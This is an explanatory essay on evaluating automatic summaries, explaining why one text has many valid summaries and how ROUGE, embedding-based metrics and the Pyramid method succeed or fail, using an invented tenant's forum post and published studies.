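# Why human preference replaces a quality metric when one text has several valid summaries

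## Why one text has many good summaries

Automatic summarisation uses computer programs, now including language models, to shorten texts such as news articles, meeting transcripts and forum threads while keeping their important content. Sparck Jones (1998), in *Automatic summarising*, defined a summary as a reduction of a source text that selects, or generalises over, what is important in it. But it is seldom clear from a text alone which parts matter most, so careful readers write different summaries of the same page and often accept one another's versions.

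This makes it hard to say how well a program summarises. Discussions of the problem use a few terms. The source is the text to be summarised. A candidate is a summary being judged, whether a person or a program wrote it. A reference is a human-written summary used as the standard for scoring candidates. For a news article, it may be the highlights that ran alongside the story, and for a post on the discussion site Reddit, it may be the "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") line that the poster added. A metric is a fixed formula or program that scores a candidate without a person judging it. The most common metrics belong to the ROUGE family, which counts the words or word sequences that a candidate shares with one or more references. People can also judge candidates. In a rating, a person scores one candidate on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7. In a comparison, a person picks the better of two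 candidates for the same source. A valid summary is one that a competent reader would accept as a good summary of the source.

A summary has no single right answer, unlike a multiplication problem. The product of 17 and 24 is 408, so a program can check a pupil's answer against that number and mark any other wrong. A sentence also has many good translations, but Passonneau and Nenkova (2003) pointed out in *Evaluating Content Selection in Human- or Machine-Generated Summaries* that a translator at least has a fairly well-defined goal, to say in one language roughly what the original says in another. Someone writing a summary also has to decide what to say, how much of it, in what order and for what purpose.

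### A tenant's post

The following example is invented. A tenant writes to a housing forum. The boiler has been out for three weeks, the landlord offers ten percent off the rent, and the tenant asks whether to withhold rent. Here are three candidates:

- V1: "Boiler broken for three weeks and landlord offers ten percent off. Should I withhold rent?"
- V2: "Landlord has left us without heat for three weeks. Can I stop paying?"
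- F: "Boiler broken for three weeks and landlord offers ten percent off. Should I pay extra rent?"

V1 and V2 are both valid. They differ in content, because V2 leaves out the landlord's offer. They differ in wording almost throughout. V2 is also a little shorter, and it would suit a reader who only wants to know what kind of dispute this is. (A strict reader might object that the post mentions a boiler and not heat, but most people would let the inference pass.)

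F is false. It reads as smoothly as V1 and repeats nearly all of it, but someone who saw only F would think the tenant was considering paying more. A summary is faithful if the source supports what it says, and F is not faithful. So a source can have many valid summaries and many wrong ones, and a wrong summary can resemble a valid one more closely than another valid summary does.

### Which content people select

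The oldest evidence that people select differently dates from when machines summarised texts by copying out sentences. In 1958 Hans Peter Luhn of IBM described such a method in *The Automatic Creation of Literature Abstracts*. An IBM 704 computer scored the significance of each word in an article from the frequency and distribution of its words, used those scores to rate each sentence, and printed the top-scoring sentences as an "auto-abstract".

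Rath, Resnick and Savage (1961), in *The formation of abstracts by the selection of sentences*, compared word-frequency methods of this type with people selecting sentences by hand. People's selections varied considerably more than the machine methods', which differed very little from one another. The people still differed less than if they had picked sentences at random, but their choices had very little in common with the machines'. Passonneau and Nenkova report that six people in the study each selected 20 sentences from each of ten *Scientific American* articles, and that on average all six agreed on 1.6 of the 20, or 8%.

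That number probably exaggerates the disagreement, because a single dissenter among the six people was enough to exclude a sentence, and two sentences that carry the same fact counted as a mismatch. It is harder to explain away another result from the same experiment, that people agreed with their own earlier selections only 55% of the time. In the companion paper, *Part II. The reliability of people in selecting sentences*, Resnick (1961) found some reliability between people and within one person, but it was low in both cases. Resnick suggested, only as a possibility, that an article may have many equally representative sets of sentences and no single best one. Carelessness or vague instructions could produce the same pattern. Still, a person who picks one sentence in the first sitting and another in the second may have found the two about equally good, without changing their mind about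 the article.

In 2003, van Halteren and Teufel collected 50 summaries of a single text for *Examining the consensus between human summaries*. The text was a BBC report of about 600 words on the killing of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn, and each summary was roughly 100 words long. They broke every summary into units of information smaller than a sentence, which they called factoids. For instance, "The police have arrested a white Dutch man" contains five: someone arrested a suspect, the police did it, and the suspect is white, Dutch and male. Each summary contained between 32 and 55 factoids. Together the summaries contained 256 different factoids, and the count was still rising as they added summaries.

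They had considered four possible patterns: everyone might agree on the content, people might fall into groups with different points of view, some facts might count as more important than others despite no general agreement, or the selection might be random. The third pattern fitted best, and no clear groups emerged. Only three factoids appeared in all 50 summaries, and together they amount to "Fortuyn was murdered." Factoids found in at least 90% of the summaries added that he was a politician and that the weapon was a gun. Those found in at least 50% were enough for a 47-word summary, which included the radio station where he died, his campaign on immigration, the threats he had received and the arrest. To fill 100 words, the researchers had to include factoids that appeared in as few as 30% of the summaries.

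These results come from one text, and 40 of the 50 writers were Dutch students working in English. Some of the variety was error or embellishment, since 87 of the 256 factoids were not in the source. But the other 169 were, and even the fullest summary had room for no more than about a third of them.

Skilled writers given the same brief also include different facts in their summaries. Passonneau and Nenkova print four 100-word summaries of one set of news articles about the 1998 crisis at Philippine Airlines. All four mention a debt of about two billion dollars and the airline's shutdown. Two mention Cathay Pacific, a possible rescuer, and only one reports that the company laid off 5,000 of its 13,000 workers, but none of these choices looks like a mistake.

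### How they word it

Two people who select the same fact still tend to phrase it differently. *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) gives an example from six summaries of an industrial espionage case, in which the executive José Ignacio López went from General Motors to Volkswagen. One writer says he left GM for VW. Another says VW hired him as a production director, a third mentions his "alleged recruitment", and a fourth says he and seven colleagues moved "overnight". A reader recognises the same event in all of them, but a program that matches strings of letters finds little in common beyond the names, which the writers spell inconsistently.

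In *References Matter*, Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured this variety in three collections that hold several human summaries of each source. For every pair of summaries of the same source, they computed how many words and phrases the two shared, how similar their grammatical patterns were, and how close they were in meaning. They estimated closeness in meaning by converting each summary to a list of numbers and measuring how close the two lists were. The summaries tended to resemble one another in grammar, and less so in wording and meaning. They were more alike in the collection with the tightest guidelines for writers, and the researchers suspect that the guidelines are the reason.

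They also found that summaries by language models varied less than summaries by people. Rath and colleagues saw something similar in 1961 with much cruder machines. Similar summaries from different programs are therefore poor evidence that a text has only one right summary, since they may only reflect how similar the programs are.

### Length, reader and purpose

Coverage is the share of a source's important content that a summary conveys. More coverage usually takes more words, and the source doesn't determine how much extra length is worth accepting for it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) judged summaries of Reddit posts by how faithfully they conveyed the post to someone who could read only the summary. They limited summaries to 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), but they still had to weigh length against coverage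 within that limit, and they described their decision as arbitrary. A shorter or longer summary might be better, depending on its purpose.

Sparck Jones was mainly concerned with a summary's purpose, and listed three factors in it: the situation in which people will use the summary, the audience, and the use they will make of it. A marketing department preparing a particular sales drive needs a different summary of a product report than engineers do. On this view, there is no such thing as a general-purpose summary, and even a good summary will fail some readers. In the tenant's case, a housing adviser would want to know about the ten percent offer, which V1 includes, but someone skimming the forum for disputes about heating could do without it.

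If people disagree partly because each imagines a different purpose, stating the purpose should reduce their disagreement. An experiment in *Neural Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues, 2019) tests this. Workers summarised 100 news articles, which averaged about 17 sentences, and highlighted the sentences they had drawn on. In one version they covered whatever they thought most important, and in the other they had to answer three questions about the article. The table gives the average number of sentences per article that reached each level of agreement among five workers.

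| Workers who highlighted the sentence | Free choice | Three questions to answer |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| At least three | 0.63 | 1.39 |
| At least one | 5.41 | 4.52 |

When workers chose freely, a majority agreed on about 12% of the sentences that anyone had highlighted. When they were given the questions, the figure rose to 31%. So an unstated purpose accounts for a good part of the variation, but much remains even when everyone has the same three questions. Workers also still chose their own wording. Two who answered questions about a failed auction of the sign from Yankee Stadium both named the sign's owner and the years it had hung there, but in quite different sentences.

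People also tend to agree less on what to include as summaries get longer. Passonneau and Nenkova cite earlier work by Jing and others in which people agreed well on the content of very short summaries but less well when they had to produce longer ones. In *Centroid-based summarization of multiple documents*, a study of extracts from groups of related documents, agreement between judges was high overall but dropped when the extracts grew from 10% of the original length to 20 or 30%. The paper's explanation is that the few most important sentences are easy to spot. This fits the Fortuyn summaries, where the murder clearly had to be included but writers could choose what to add.

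### Ranking systems and steering training

How much this matters depends on how the quality measure is used. A developer can use it to rank finished systems, for example by running two summarising programs on several hundred sources and comparing their average scores. A developer can also use it to train a single model. The model writes a candidate summary, the measure scores it, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring summaries more likely. Stiennon and colleagues trained a model this way, with one score for each complete summary.

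Ranking summarisation programs by average score can tolerate fairly large errors on individual summaries. If a measure is randomly off by about 10 points on each summary, the error in an average over 100 sources is about 1 point, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of sources. Even a consistent bias matters little if it affects both programs equally. Kryściński and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Owczarzak and others in which the ranking of whole systems stayed stable despite inconsistent human judgements, while the ranking of individual summaries benefited from more consistent ones. Casola and colleagues note that researchers typically design summarisation metrics to compare models across a dataset, not to judge one summary.

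Training requires a better measure than ranking finished systems does, because the model has to learn which of its possible summaries of the same source is better. For the tenant's post, a useful measure must score F below both V1 and V2, and score V1 and V2 about the same unless they differ in a way that a reader would accept as a reason to separate them. Random errors still partly cancel over many training steps, but a bias does not. If the measure favours summaries that sound like V1, every step pushes the model towards V1's phrasing, nearly all of which F shares. The same measure might still rank two finished systems correctly.

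A program learning multiplication can train against a single correct answer, such as 408, but the tenant's post has no single correct summary. If we treated either V1 or V2 as the official answer, the other's harmless differences would count as faults. Training therefore needs something to stand in for a correct answer.

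## How word-overlap metrics score summaries, and where they fail

Researchers usually evaluate a summary by comparing it with a reference summary, mostly using the ROUGE metrics, which Chin-Yew Lin of the University of Southern California presented at a workshop in Barcelona in 2004. In the slides for his talk, *ROUGE*, Lin wrote that "everyone has his/her own good summary" and asked whether objective evaluation was still possible. He counted the words each summary shared with the reference, then checked whether systems with higher counts also did better with human judges.

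### Counting shared words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so "three weeks" is a 2-gram. In the paper that went with the talk, Lin, in *ROUGE*, defined ROUGE-N for a single reference as follows:

**ROUGE-N = (n-grams in the reference that the candidate matches) ÷ (all n-grams in the reference)**

ROUGE-1 counts matching single words, and ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of adjacent words. If a word occurs twice in the reference but once in the candidate, it counts as one match. The formula divides the number of matches by the length of the reference, so it measures recall, the share of the reference that the candidate reproduces. Extra words in the candidate don't lower the score.

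That was reasonable at the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), the evaluation series for which Lin developed the metric, because the organisers limited the length of every summary. A later version of the software also reports precision, which divides the matches by the candidate's length, and an F-measure that combines precision and recall. *A Brief Introduction of the ROUGE Summary Evaluation Package* (Lin, 2005) recommends these when nobody enforces a length limit.

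ROUGE-L takes account of word order. It finds the longest list of words that appear in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps, and divides its length by the length of the reference. Lin's example uses the reference "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score, since each shares only the pair "the gunman" with the reference. ROUGE-L gives the first candidate 3/4, because it has three words in the right order ("police", "the", "gunman"), and the second 2/4, because it has two. But "police freed the gunman" would also score 3/4, because ROUGE-L checks the order of the matching words and ignores what the other words mean.

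### Scoring the tenant's summaries

We score the tenant's three summaries using each of the two valid ones, V1 and V2, as the reference in turn. The third summary, F, is false because it changes V1's "withhold rent" to "pay extra rent", so it should score below the other valid summary each time.

| Reference | Candidate | Matching words | ROUGE-1 recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 (15 words) | F, false | 14 | 0.93 |
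| V1 (15 words) | V2, valid | 5 | 0.33 |
| V2 (13 words) | V1, valid | 5 | 0.38 |
| V2 (13 words) | F, false | 5 | 0.38 |

With V1 as the reference, the false summary (F) scores almost three times as high as the valid one (V2). ROUGE-1 only counts identical words, so V2 gets no credit for "without heat" or "stop paying", although a reader would recognise the broken boiler and the withheld rent. ROUGE-1 also gives every word the same weight. "Withhold" is one word in fifteen, so F loses one fifteenth of the score for missing it, the same as for missing "and", even though the change reverses the tenant's question.

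With V2 as the reference, the valid summary V1 and the false summary F get the same score. Both share the same five words with V2: "landlord", "for", "three", "weeks" and "I". All five are in the part that V1 and F have in common, so comparing them with V2 gives no information about the part where they differ.

Other versions of ROUGE don't help much. With V1 as the reference, ROUGE-2 gives F 0.86 and V2 0.14, and ROUGE-L gives F 0.93 and V2 0.27. With V2 as the reference, the F-measure puts V1 ahead of F, by 0.36 to 0.34, but only because F is one word longer. If the program first strips word endings, so that "paying" counts as "pay", F gains a sixth match and its recall rises to 0.46, above V1's 0.38.

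### Averaging over several references

One response is to use several references. The 2004 paper describes scoring the candidate against each reference separately and keeping the best score. In the 2005 notes, Lin writes that earlier versions of the software averaged the scores instead, and he lets users choose either method. He recommends the best score for translation, where matching one reference is enough, and the average for summarisation, where several equally good summaries very probably exist.

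If several summaries are equally good, a candidate that matches any one of them should get full marks, which an average over the references does not give it. The average makes more sense if the aim is to find consensus. In the 2004 paper, Lin argues that people normally prefer a summary that resembles what the references have in common, so it is reasonable to give extra weight to words found in several references.

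Averaging scores across references penalizes a valid summary of the tenant's post for differing from another valid one. Suppose V1 and V2 are both references. A candidate that copies V2 word for word scores 1.00 against V2 and 0.33 against V1, for an average of 0.67. Summary F, which gets the tenant's question wrong, averages 0.66, only 0.01 lower.

Taking the best match avoids this penalty, since the copy scores 1.00 and F scores 0.93. But a summarising program will rarely reproduce a reference exactly. Another valid summary, V3, reads "My heating failed three weeks ago. Am I allowed to hold back rent?" Its best score is 0.27 and its average is 0.25, both far below F's. Averaging makes the result depend less on one writer's choices, but it doesn't solve the problem, because it measures how typical a candidate's wording is, and a valid summary can have untypical wording.

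### What Lin found

These are small, invented examples, and a metric that fails on them could still be useful in practice. Lin tested ROUGE on DUC data, in which human judges had already scored summaries by competing systems. For each system he averaged the ROUGE scores and the human scores, and then computed the correlation between the two sets of averages. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that there is no such relation.)

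ROUGE scores correlated well with human judgments for 100-word summaries of single documents. In the 2001 data, which covered 12 systems, the correlations were 0.76 for ROUGE-1, 0.84 for ROUGE-2 and 0.83 for ROUGE-L when each source had one reference. In the 2002 data, with about twice as many judged summaries per system, they were 0.98 or 0.99. ROUGE did worse on 100-word summaries of several documents, where ROUGE-1's correlation ranged from 0.48 to 0.66 over three years of data. Leaving out very common words such as "the" raised that range to between 0.71 and 0.86. Lin suggested that the lower figures might come from the small number of judged summaries, often only about 30 per system.

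However, the human judges in these tests estimated how much of one human-written summary each candidate covered, not its overall quality. They could recognise a paraphrase, which ROUGE can't, but a valid summary with different content would lose marks from both. Graham (2015) objected in *Re-evaluating Automatic Summarization with BLEU and 192 Shades of ROUGE* that such scores may favour recall-based metrics, and that they ignore the order of a summary's contents, so a scrambled summary would get the same mark as the original.

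Graham therefore combined the coverage scores from DUC 2004 with ratings of linguistic quality, and tested every combination of ROUGE settings she could identify. The 192 versions' correlations with the combined scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.79. BLEU, a metric designed for translation, reached 0.80.

### Ranking systems and judging single summaries

Lin's correlations are at system level, since he averaged over many sources before comparing ROUGE with the judges. Researchers also compute correlations at summary level, and *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) gives formulas for both:

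- At system level, average each system's metric scores and human scores over all sources, then compute one correlation across the systems.
- At summary level, take one source at a time, compute the correlation across the competing summaries of that source, then average these correlations over all sources.

A metric can do well at system level and badly at summary level. Suppose that system A's summaries are always 5 points better than system B's, but that ROUGE's score for each summary is off by about 20 points at random, depending on whether the system happened to use the same words as the reference. On a single source, ROUGE will put A ahead only about 57% of the time. Averaged over 100 sources, its scores will put A ahead about 96% of the time, even though about 43 of the 100 individual comparisons are wrong.

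Measurements on real summaries show the same gap. In *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?* (2020), ROUGE-1 scores had a correlation with human evaluation of 0.78 at system level but 0.40 for individual summaries. The correlations were 0.73 and 0.32 for ROUGE-2, and 0.52 and 0.32 for ROUGE-L.

Even the system-level correlations are uncertain. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, estimated how much these correlations would change with a different sample of systems and sources. For ROUGE-2 on one set of news summaries, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation was −0.09 to 0.84. They calculated that ROUGE-2 could rank between 9% and 54% of system pairs differently from the human judges, though they thought the extremes unlikely.

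ROUGE also looks more reliable when the systems being compared are easy to rank. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, pointed out that a typical test includes systems of very different quality, while researchers normally use ROUGE to compare a new system with a slightly older one. In the papers they surveyed, the average reported improvement on a standard news dataset was 0.5 points of ROUGE-1 on a 100-point scale. Over all pairs of systems, ROUGE's correlation with human judgement was 0.45 in one collection of human scores and 0.73 in another. When they kept only pairs within 0.5 points of each other, the correlations fell to 0.08 and 0.0. These are rough estimates because there were few such pairs, but they give little reason to trust a half-point gain.

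For training, the summary-level correlation is what matters. Böhm, Gao and colleagues measured it in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), using ratings that other researchers had collected for 500 news articles. Each article had five summaries, four written by programs and one by a person. Five crowd workers rated the overall quality of each summary on a three-point scale from −1 to 1. The correlations between the ROUGE scores and the average ratings were only about 0.26 to 0.30.

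Böhm and colleagues also checked whether ROUGE could identify good summaries, which they defined as those with an average rating of at least 0.5 that ranked in the top two for their article. About 60% of the summaries that ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L identified as good did not meet this definition, and the metrics missed more than half of the summaries that did. If every article had exactly two good summaries, someone choosing at random would also be wrong 60% of the time. Some articles may have had fewer, in which case ROUGE did better than chance. Five ratings on a three-point scale are also a rough measure of quality, which limits how well any metric could correlate with them. Still, a model trained on ROUGE scores would often learn to prefer the worse summary.

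*Why is ROUGE so popular?*, a blog post by Reiter, describes similar evidence from medicine. His student Francesco Moramarco and colleagues studied computer-generated summaries of medical consultations, which doctors correct before release. They compared several metrics with the number of mistakes in each summary and the time doctors needed to fix them. Edit distance, which counts the character changes needed to turn one text into another, was a better predictor than any of seven versions of ROUGE. But its correlation with editing time was only 0.55, and Reiter thinks a useful metric needs at least 0.7.

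### Matching meanings instead of words

Lin's 2004 slides listed synonyms and paraphrases as work in progress. Later metrics handle them with embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to words so that words with similar meanings get similar numbers. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) uses the language model BERT, which takes the surrounding sentence into account, so "bank" gets different numbers in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans.

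BERTScore pairs each word in the reference with the most similar word in the candidate, and averages these similarities to get recall. It then pairs each candidate word with the most similar reference word to get precision, and combines the two into an F-measure. Zhang and colleagues give the reference "people like foreign cars" as an example. Older metrics score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", because the first shares more words with the reference. BERTScore can match "foreign" with "imported" and "like" with "prefer".

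Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, trained a model to predict human ratings. They first made about 6.5 million altered Wikipedia sentences by replacing words, dropping words, or translating sentences into another language and back, and trained BERT to predict several measures of similarity between the original and altered versions. They then trained it on human ratings of candidate texts. On one set of translations, BLEURT's rank correlation with human ratings averaged 0.63, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 for BERTScore and 0.32 for a version of BLEU. They tested it on translations and on short texts generated from data, but not on summaries.

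In the tenant's case, these metrics should fix part of the problem, since V2's "stop paying" would get some credit for its similarity to "withhold rent". In a 2021 study, Deutsch and colleagues found that BERTScore had significantly better summary-level correlations than the other metrics on two of their three sets of human scores. But on the data that Böhm and colleagues used, a simpler method that compared BERT embeddings of whole summaries reached correlations of only 0.31 to 0.34, barely better than ROUGE.

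Handling synonyms barely lowers F's score, because F still repeats nearly all of V1. *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025) tests this kind of error. The researchers used a language model to make each sentence in some reference summaries false by changing a few words. ROUGE-L and BERTScore scores fell only slightly.

In *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality*, Deutsch and Roth (2020) measured how much of each metric's score came from phrases that experts had marked as carrying the same information in both summaries. On average, it was 25% for ROUGE-1 and 15% for BERTScore. Most of the matches were between words that indicate the topic, such as nouns, or between common words such as "the". A high score may therefore mean that two summaries are about the same subject, even if they contain different facts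 about it.

BERTScore and BLEURT also depend on a reference, and neither uses the source. V2 doesn't mention the landlord's offer, so if V2 is the reference and one candidate gives the offer as ten percent and another as fifty, neither metric can determine which is right, however well it matches text. Several references could fill some of these gaps, but *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) notes that most neural metrics, unlike ROUGE, come without clear instructions for using more than one reference.

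### The case for ROUGE

ROUGE became the standard despite these problems mainly because manual evaluation takes so long. Lin estimated that even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of DUC would take more than 3,000 hours of human work. A developer who changes a model every day can't wait for that, but can run ROUGE on thousands of summaries immediately.

ROUGE is also repeatable. The same software with the same settings always gives the same score, and the low cost lets researchers use far more sources than human judges could read. In their 2022 study, Deutsch and colleagues found that system rankings by automatic metrics hardly changed when they drew new samples of the same size as the full test set of 11,490 news articles. Rankings by human judges, who had scored only 100 articles, varied noticeably more. (A stable ranking can of course be stably wrong.)

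A shared metric lets researchers safely compare results across papers without rerunning each other's systems, but only if the papers used the same software and settings. *CiteBench* (2022) reproduced earlier systems that write about citations in scientific papers and found that switching from one ROUGE package to another raised scores by about 3 points, mainly because only one of the packages stripped word endings by default. That is six times the typical improvement that Deutsch and colleagues found in summarisation papers.

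ROUGE is most useful when systems' scores differ widely. Deutsch and colleagues accept that a gap of 5 to 10 points usually identifies the better system, and that many small gains over several years probably add up to real progress even if some are illusory. To tell similar systems apart, they recommend more human evaluation and suggest that people compare those systems' summaries in pairs.

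## What more references can and cannot repair

Averaging ROUGE scores over several references rewards typical wording, so it did little to help the valid summaries of the tenant's post. References are more useful if someone first works out which facts they share. Nenkova and Passonneau's *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (2004) introduced the Pyramid method for doing this. They accepted that no source has a single best summary, and took this as "a foundation rather than an obstacle". The method still scores each candidate against a fixed standard, but the standard is a weighted list of facts, which many different summaries can meet equally well.

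### Building a pyramid

First, several people summarize the same source. An annotator then looks for content that recurs across the summaries. Each piece of shared content becomes a summary content unit, which can be as short as a date but no longer than a clause. The annotator labels each unit in their own words, so two writers can contribute to the same unit without sharing any wording.

In the six summaries of the industrial espionage case, Nenkova and colleagues group the different descriptions of José Ignacio López's move into one unit, "Lopez left GM for VW". One sentence mentions his recruitment without naming the recruiter, but it still counts because the rest of that summary identifies VW. Three of the six also date the move to March 1993, which gives a second unit. The other parts of the six sentences go into further units. The annotator splits anything that only one writer included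 into clauses and makes each clause a unit.

A unit's weight is the number of summaries that contain it, so López's move has a weight of 6 and its date a weight of 3. Sorting the units by weight usually produces a pyramid, with a few units at the top that appear in every summary and many at the bottom that appear in only one. In the four Philippine Airlines summaries, Passonneau and Nenkova found 35 units: 2 with a weight of 4, 6 with a weight of 3, 12 with a weight of 2 and 15 with a weight of 1.

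### Scoring a candidate

To score a candidate, an annotator finds its units and adds up their weights. A unit that isn't in the pyramid has a weight of zero. The score is then:

**Pyramid score = (total weight of the candidate's units) ÷ (highest total weight possible with that number of units)**

Suppose four people wrote references, and the pyramid has two units of weight 4, four of weight 3, and some lighter ones. A candidate with four units can reach at most 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 14. There are six ways to choose two of the four weight-3 units, so six different summaries reach 14 and get a perfect score. A candidate whose units have weights of 4, 3, 3 and 1 totals 11 and scores 11/14, or 0.79. It loses three points because it includes a fact that only one writer chose instead of one that all four chose.

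This formula favors very short summaries. A candidate with a single unit of weight 4 would get a perfect score of 4/4. Nenkova and colleagues also define a modified score, which divides by the highest total weight possible with the average number of units in the references. If the references average four units, the one-unit summary gets 4/14, or 0.29. When DUC used the method in 2005, the modified score was less sensitive to annotators' mistakes and distinguished better between systems.

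The tenant's post shows what the method gains over ROUGE. The references here are V1 and V3 ("My heating failed three weeks ago. Am I allowed to hold back rent?"). Both say that the heating has failed, that it has been out for three weeks, and that the tenant is asking about withholding rent, so each of these units has a weight of 2. Only V1 mentions the landlord's offer, so that unit has a weight of 1. V2 contains the three heavier units and also blames the landlord, which neither reference does. It scores 6/7, or 0.86. The false summary F contains the broken heating, the three weeks and the offer, but gets the question wrong, so it scores 5/7, or 0.71.

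The valid summary now beats the false one only because of the second reference. With V1 alone, every unit has weight 1, and V2 and F tie at 3/4.

### How many references are enough

Nenkova and colleagues tested this on three groups of about ten news articles each. Each group already had four human summaries of 100 words, and students with strong verbal skills wrote six more for each group. The researchers then scored each of the ten summaries using pyramids made from different combinations of the other nine.

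With a single reference, one summary's pyramid score ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 0.8, depending on whose summary served as the reference. With some references, it scored lower than a noticeably less informative summary. Once the pyramid contained five references, this no longer happened with any combination.

To measure how often such errors occurred, the researchers took the nine-reference pyramid as the standard. They counted two summaries as equally informative if their scores differed by less than 0.06, about how much a score changes when a different person annotates. A smaller pyramid could make three kinds of error: it could separate two equal summaries, miss a real difference, or rank the worse summary higher. The table gives the total error rate and, for pairs that really differed, the rate of reversals.

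The last two columns come from a related test. The researchers ranked five summaries using the other five as references, then compared the result with the nine-reference ranking. Nenkova and Passonneau ran the same test with a score that counts shared words, ignoring very common ones.

| References | Total error | Order reversed | Rank correlation, Pyramid | Rank correlation, shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
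| 1 | 35% | 8% | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 26% | 3% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 18% | 1% | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 14% | 0% | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 10% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.33 |

The researchers concluded that four or five references balance effort and stability well. However, the smaller pyramids reuse references from the nine-reference standard, so some of the agreement is automatic. The test also measures whether scores stabilize, and stable scores could still measure quality poorly. The perfect correlation in the last row comes from only three pyramids.

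The last column suggests that more references do little to help a metric that only counts words rank summaries of the same source. Correlations are again higher when scores are averaged over many sources. For the 25 programs in the 2005 evaluation, the correlation between average ROUGE-2 scores and average modified Pyramid scores was 0.90.

Teufel and van Halteren, who had earlier studied the Fortuyn summaries, arrived at a very different number, 20 to 30 references. Nenkova and colleagues attribute the difference to how each team defined stability. Teufel and van Halteren required an average rank correlation above 0.95, however small the differences between summaries. Suppose six systems score 0.69, 0.68, 0.67, 0.66, 0.65 and 0.64 with one set of references, and the same scores in reverse order with another. The rank correlation is −1, the worst possible, but no system's score changes by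 more than 0.05. The 0.06 rule treats all six as equal both times.

So five references are enough to find large differences in content, but training often depends on small ones, and finding those takes many more.

### ROUGE scores with different references

Most summarisation datasets have only one reference per source. In *References Matter*, Casola and colleagues surveyed summarisation papers from three language-technology conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that 79% used ROUGE and 44% used BERTScore. They then tested how much the choice of reference affects the results, using three collections: news articles with 11 human summaries each, documents from 12 genres with five summaries each, and news articles with up to four summaries of at most 75 characters each.

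They first scored each human summary against the others for the same source. If ROUGE measured quality, competent human summaries should score well, but their average ROUGE-L scores were only 28.5, 27.5 and 24.9 out of 100. In the first news collection, the ROUGE-1 scores of the human summaries of a single article spanned about 35 points on average, while those of all the programs' summaries spanned less than 20.

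One of the 11 summaries in that collection is the set of highlights published with the article, which is the usual reference for this dataset. When the researchers scored the highlights against the other ten summaries, the highlights ranked below almost every summarization program on metrics that count shared words, such as ROUGE. By that measure, the highlights are not a typical human summary.

The researchers next picked one reference at random for each source, ranked the programs, and repeated this 100 times. In the first news collection, which had 20 programs, the average correlation between two of these rankings was 0.51 for ROUGE-1, so about a quarter of all pairs of programs changed places when the references changed. The correlation was 0.79 for BERTScore, with about a tenth of the pairs changing places, and 0.86 for BLEURT, with fewer changing places.

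Rankings were much more stable for the very short summaries, where the stability of ROUGE-1 rankings reached 0.99. Casola and colleagues suspect the length limit explains this, which would fit the earlier evidence that people agree more about short summaries. But the four language models tested were also easier to rank on the short summaries, where their ROUGE-1 scores ranged from 37 to 48. On the longer news summaries, the same four scored within two points of each other.

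Adding references made the rankings more stable. On the first news collection, ROUGE needed five to ten references to become as stable as BERTScore was with one, when each summary was scored by its best-matching reference. Averaging over references worked better than taking the best match, and with more than three references, average ROUGE-L scores were more stable than BERTScore.

More stable rankings don't necessarily mean better judgments of quality. For older programs, adding references made the metrics' scores for individual summaries correlate better with human ratings. For the four newer language models, whose summaries raters typically scored above the human references, adding references made no difference or slightly weakened an already weak correlation.

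### Automating the annotation

The Pyramid method takes a lot of human work. *PreSumm* (2025) notes that DUC and its successor, TAC, used it for several years, with about 50 systems a year. In the 2005 evaluation, annotators had 27 summaries to annotate for each of 20 topics. For the six topics that two people annotated independently, the pyramids had between 88 and 171 units, and an annotator had to look for each unit in each summary, making about 2,400 to 4,600 decisions per topic. The two annotators agreed only moderately about which units a summary contained, although their scores differed by just 0.06 on average.

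Nobody has a precise definition of a unit, so *QAPyramid* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) replaces units with questions and answers about each verb in a reference, such as "What did something develop?" This also allows partial credit. If a reference says that a British firm developed a vaccine, and the candidate says only that the vaccine took 30 years to develop, the candidate gets credit for the development but not for the firm.

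The method doesn't need experts, and the crowd workers who checked whether summaries contained the answers agreed well with one another. But scoring ten systems on 50 articles took 8,910 judgments, each made by three workers. At 20 cents per worker for every two or three judgments, that cost roughly $2,000, and the researchers left out the other 450 articles in their dataset because of their budget.

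The results again show the advantage of matching meaning. GPT-4 and BRIO, a smaller model trained on this type of news summary, scored nearly the same, at 0.55 and 0.56. GPT-4 was far behind on ROUGE-2's F-measure, with 0.13 against BRIO's 0.24. However, this version uses one reference per article and gives every answer the same weight, so it still depends on one writer's choice of content. It also measures recall, so a summary that copied the entire source would get a perfect score unless the researchers added a penalty for length.

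Language models can now both extract the units and look for them in candidates. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) describes a system that does this for programs that answer questions using retrieved documents. It scored every entry in a 2024 evaluation on all 301 topics, which would have been too expensive with human assessors. Its overall score for each program agreed closely with human assessments, but the models were less likely than people to judge that an answer contained a fact.

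It is less clear how much the units themselves contribute. *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (Nawrath, Nowak and colleagues, 2024) compares human and automatic units with a simpler method, splitting the reference into sentences. Units helped most in ranking short summaries, and may help less with longer summaries or whole systems.

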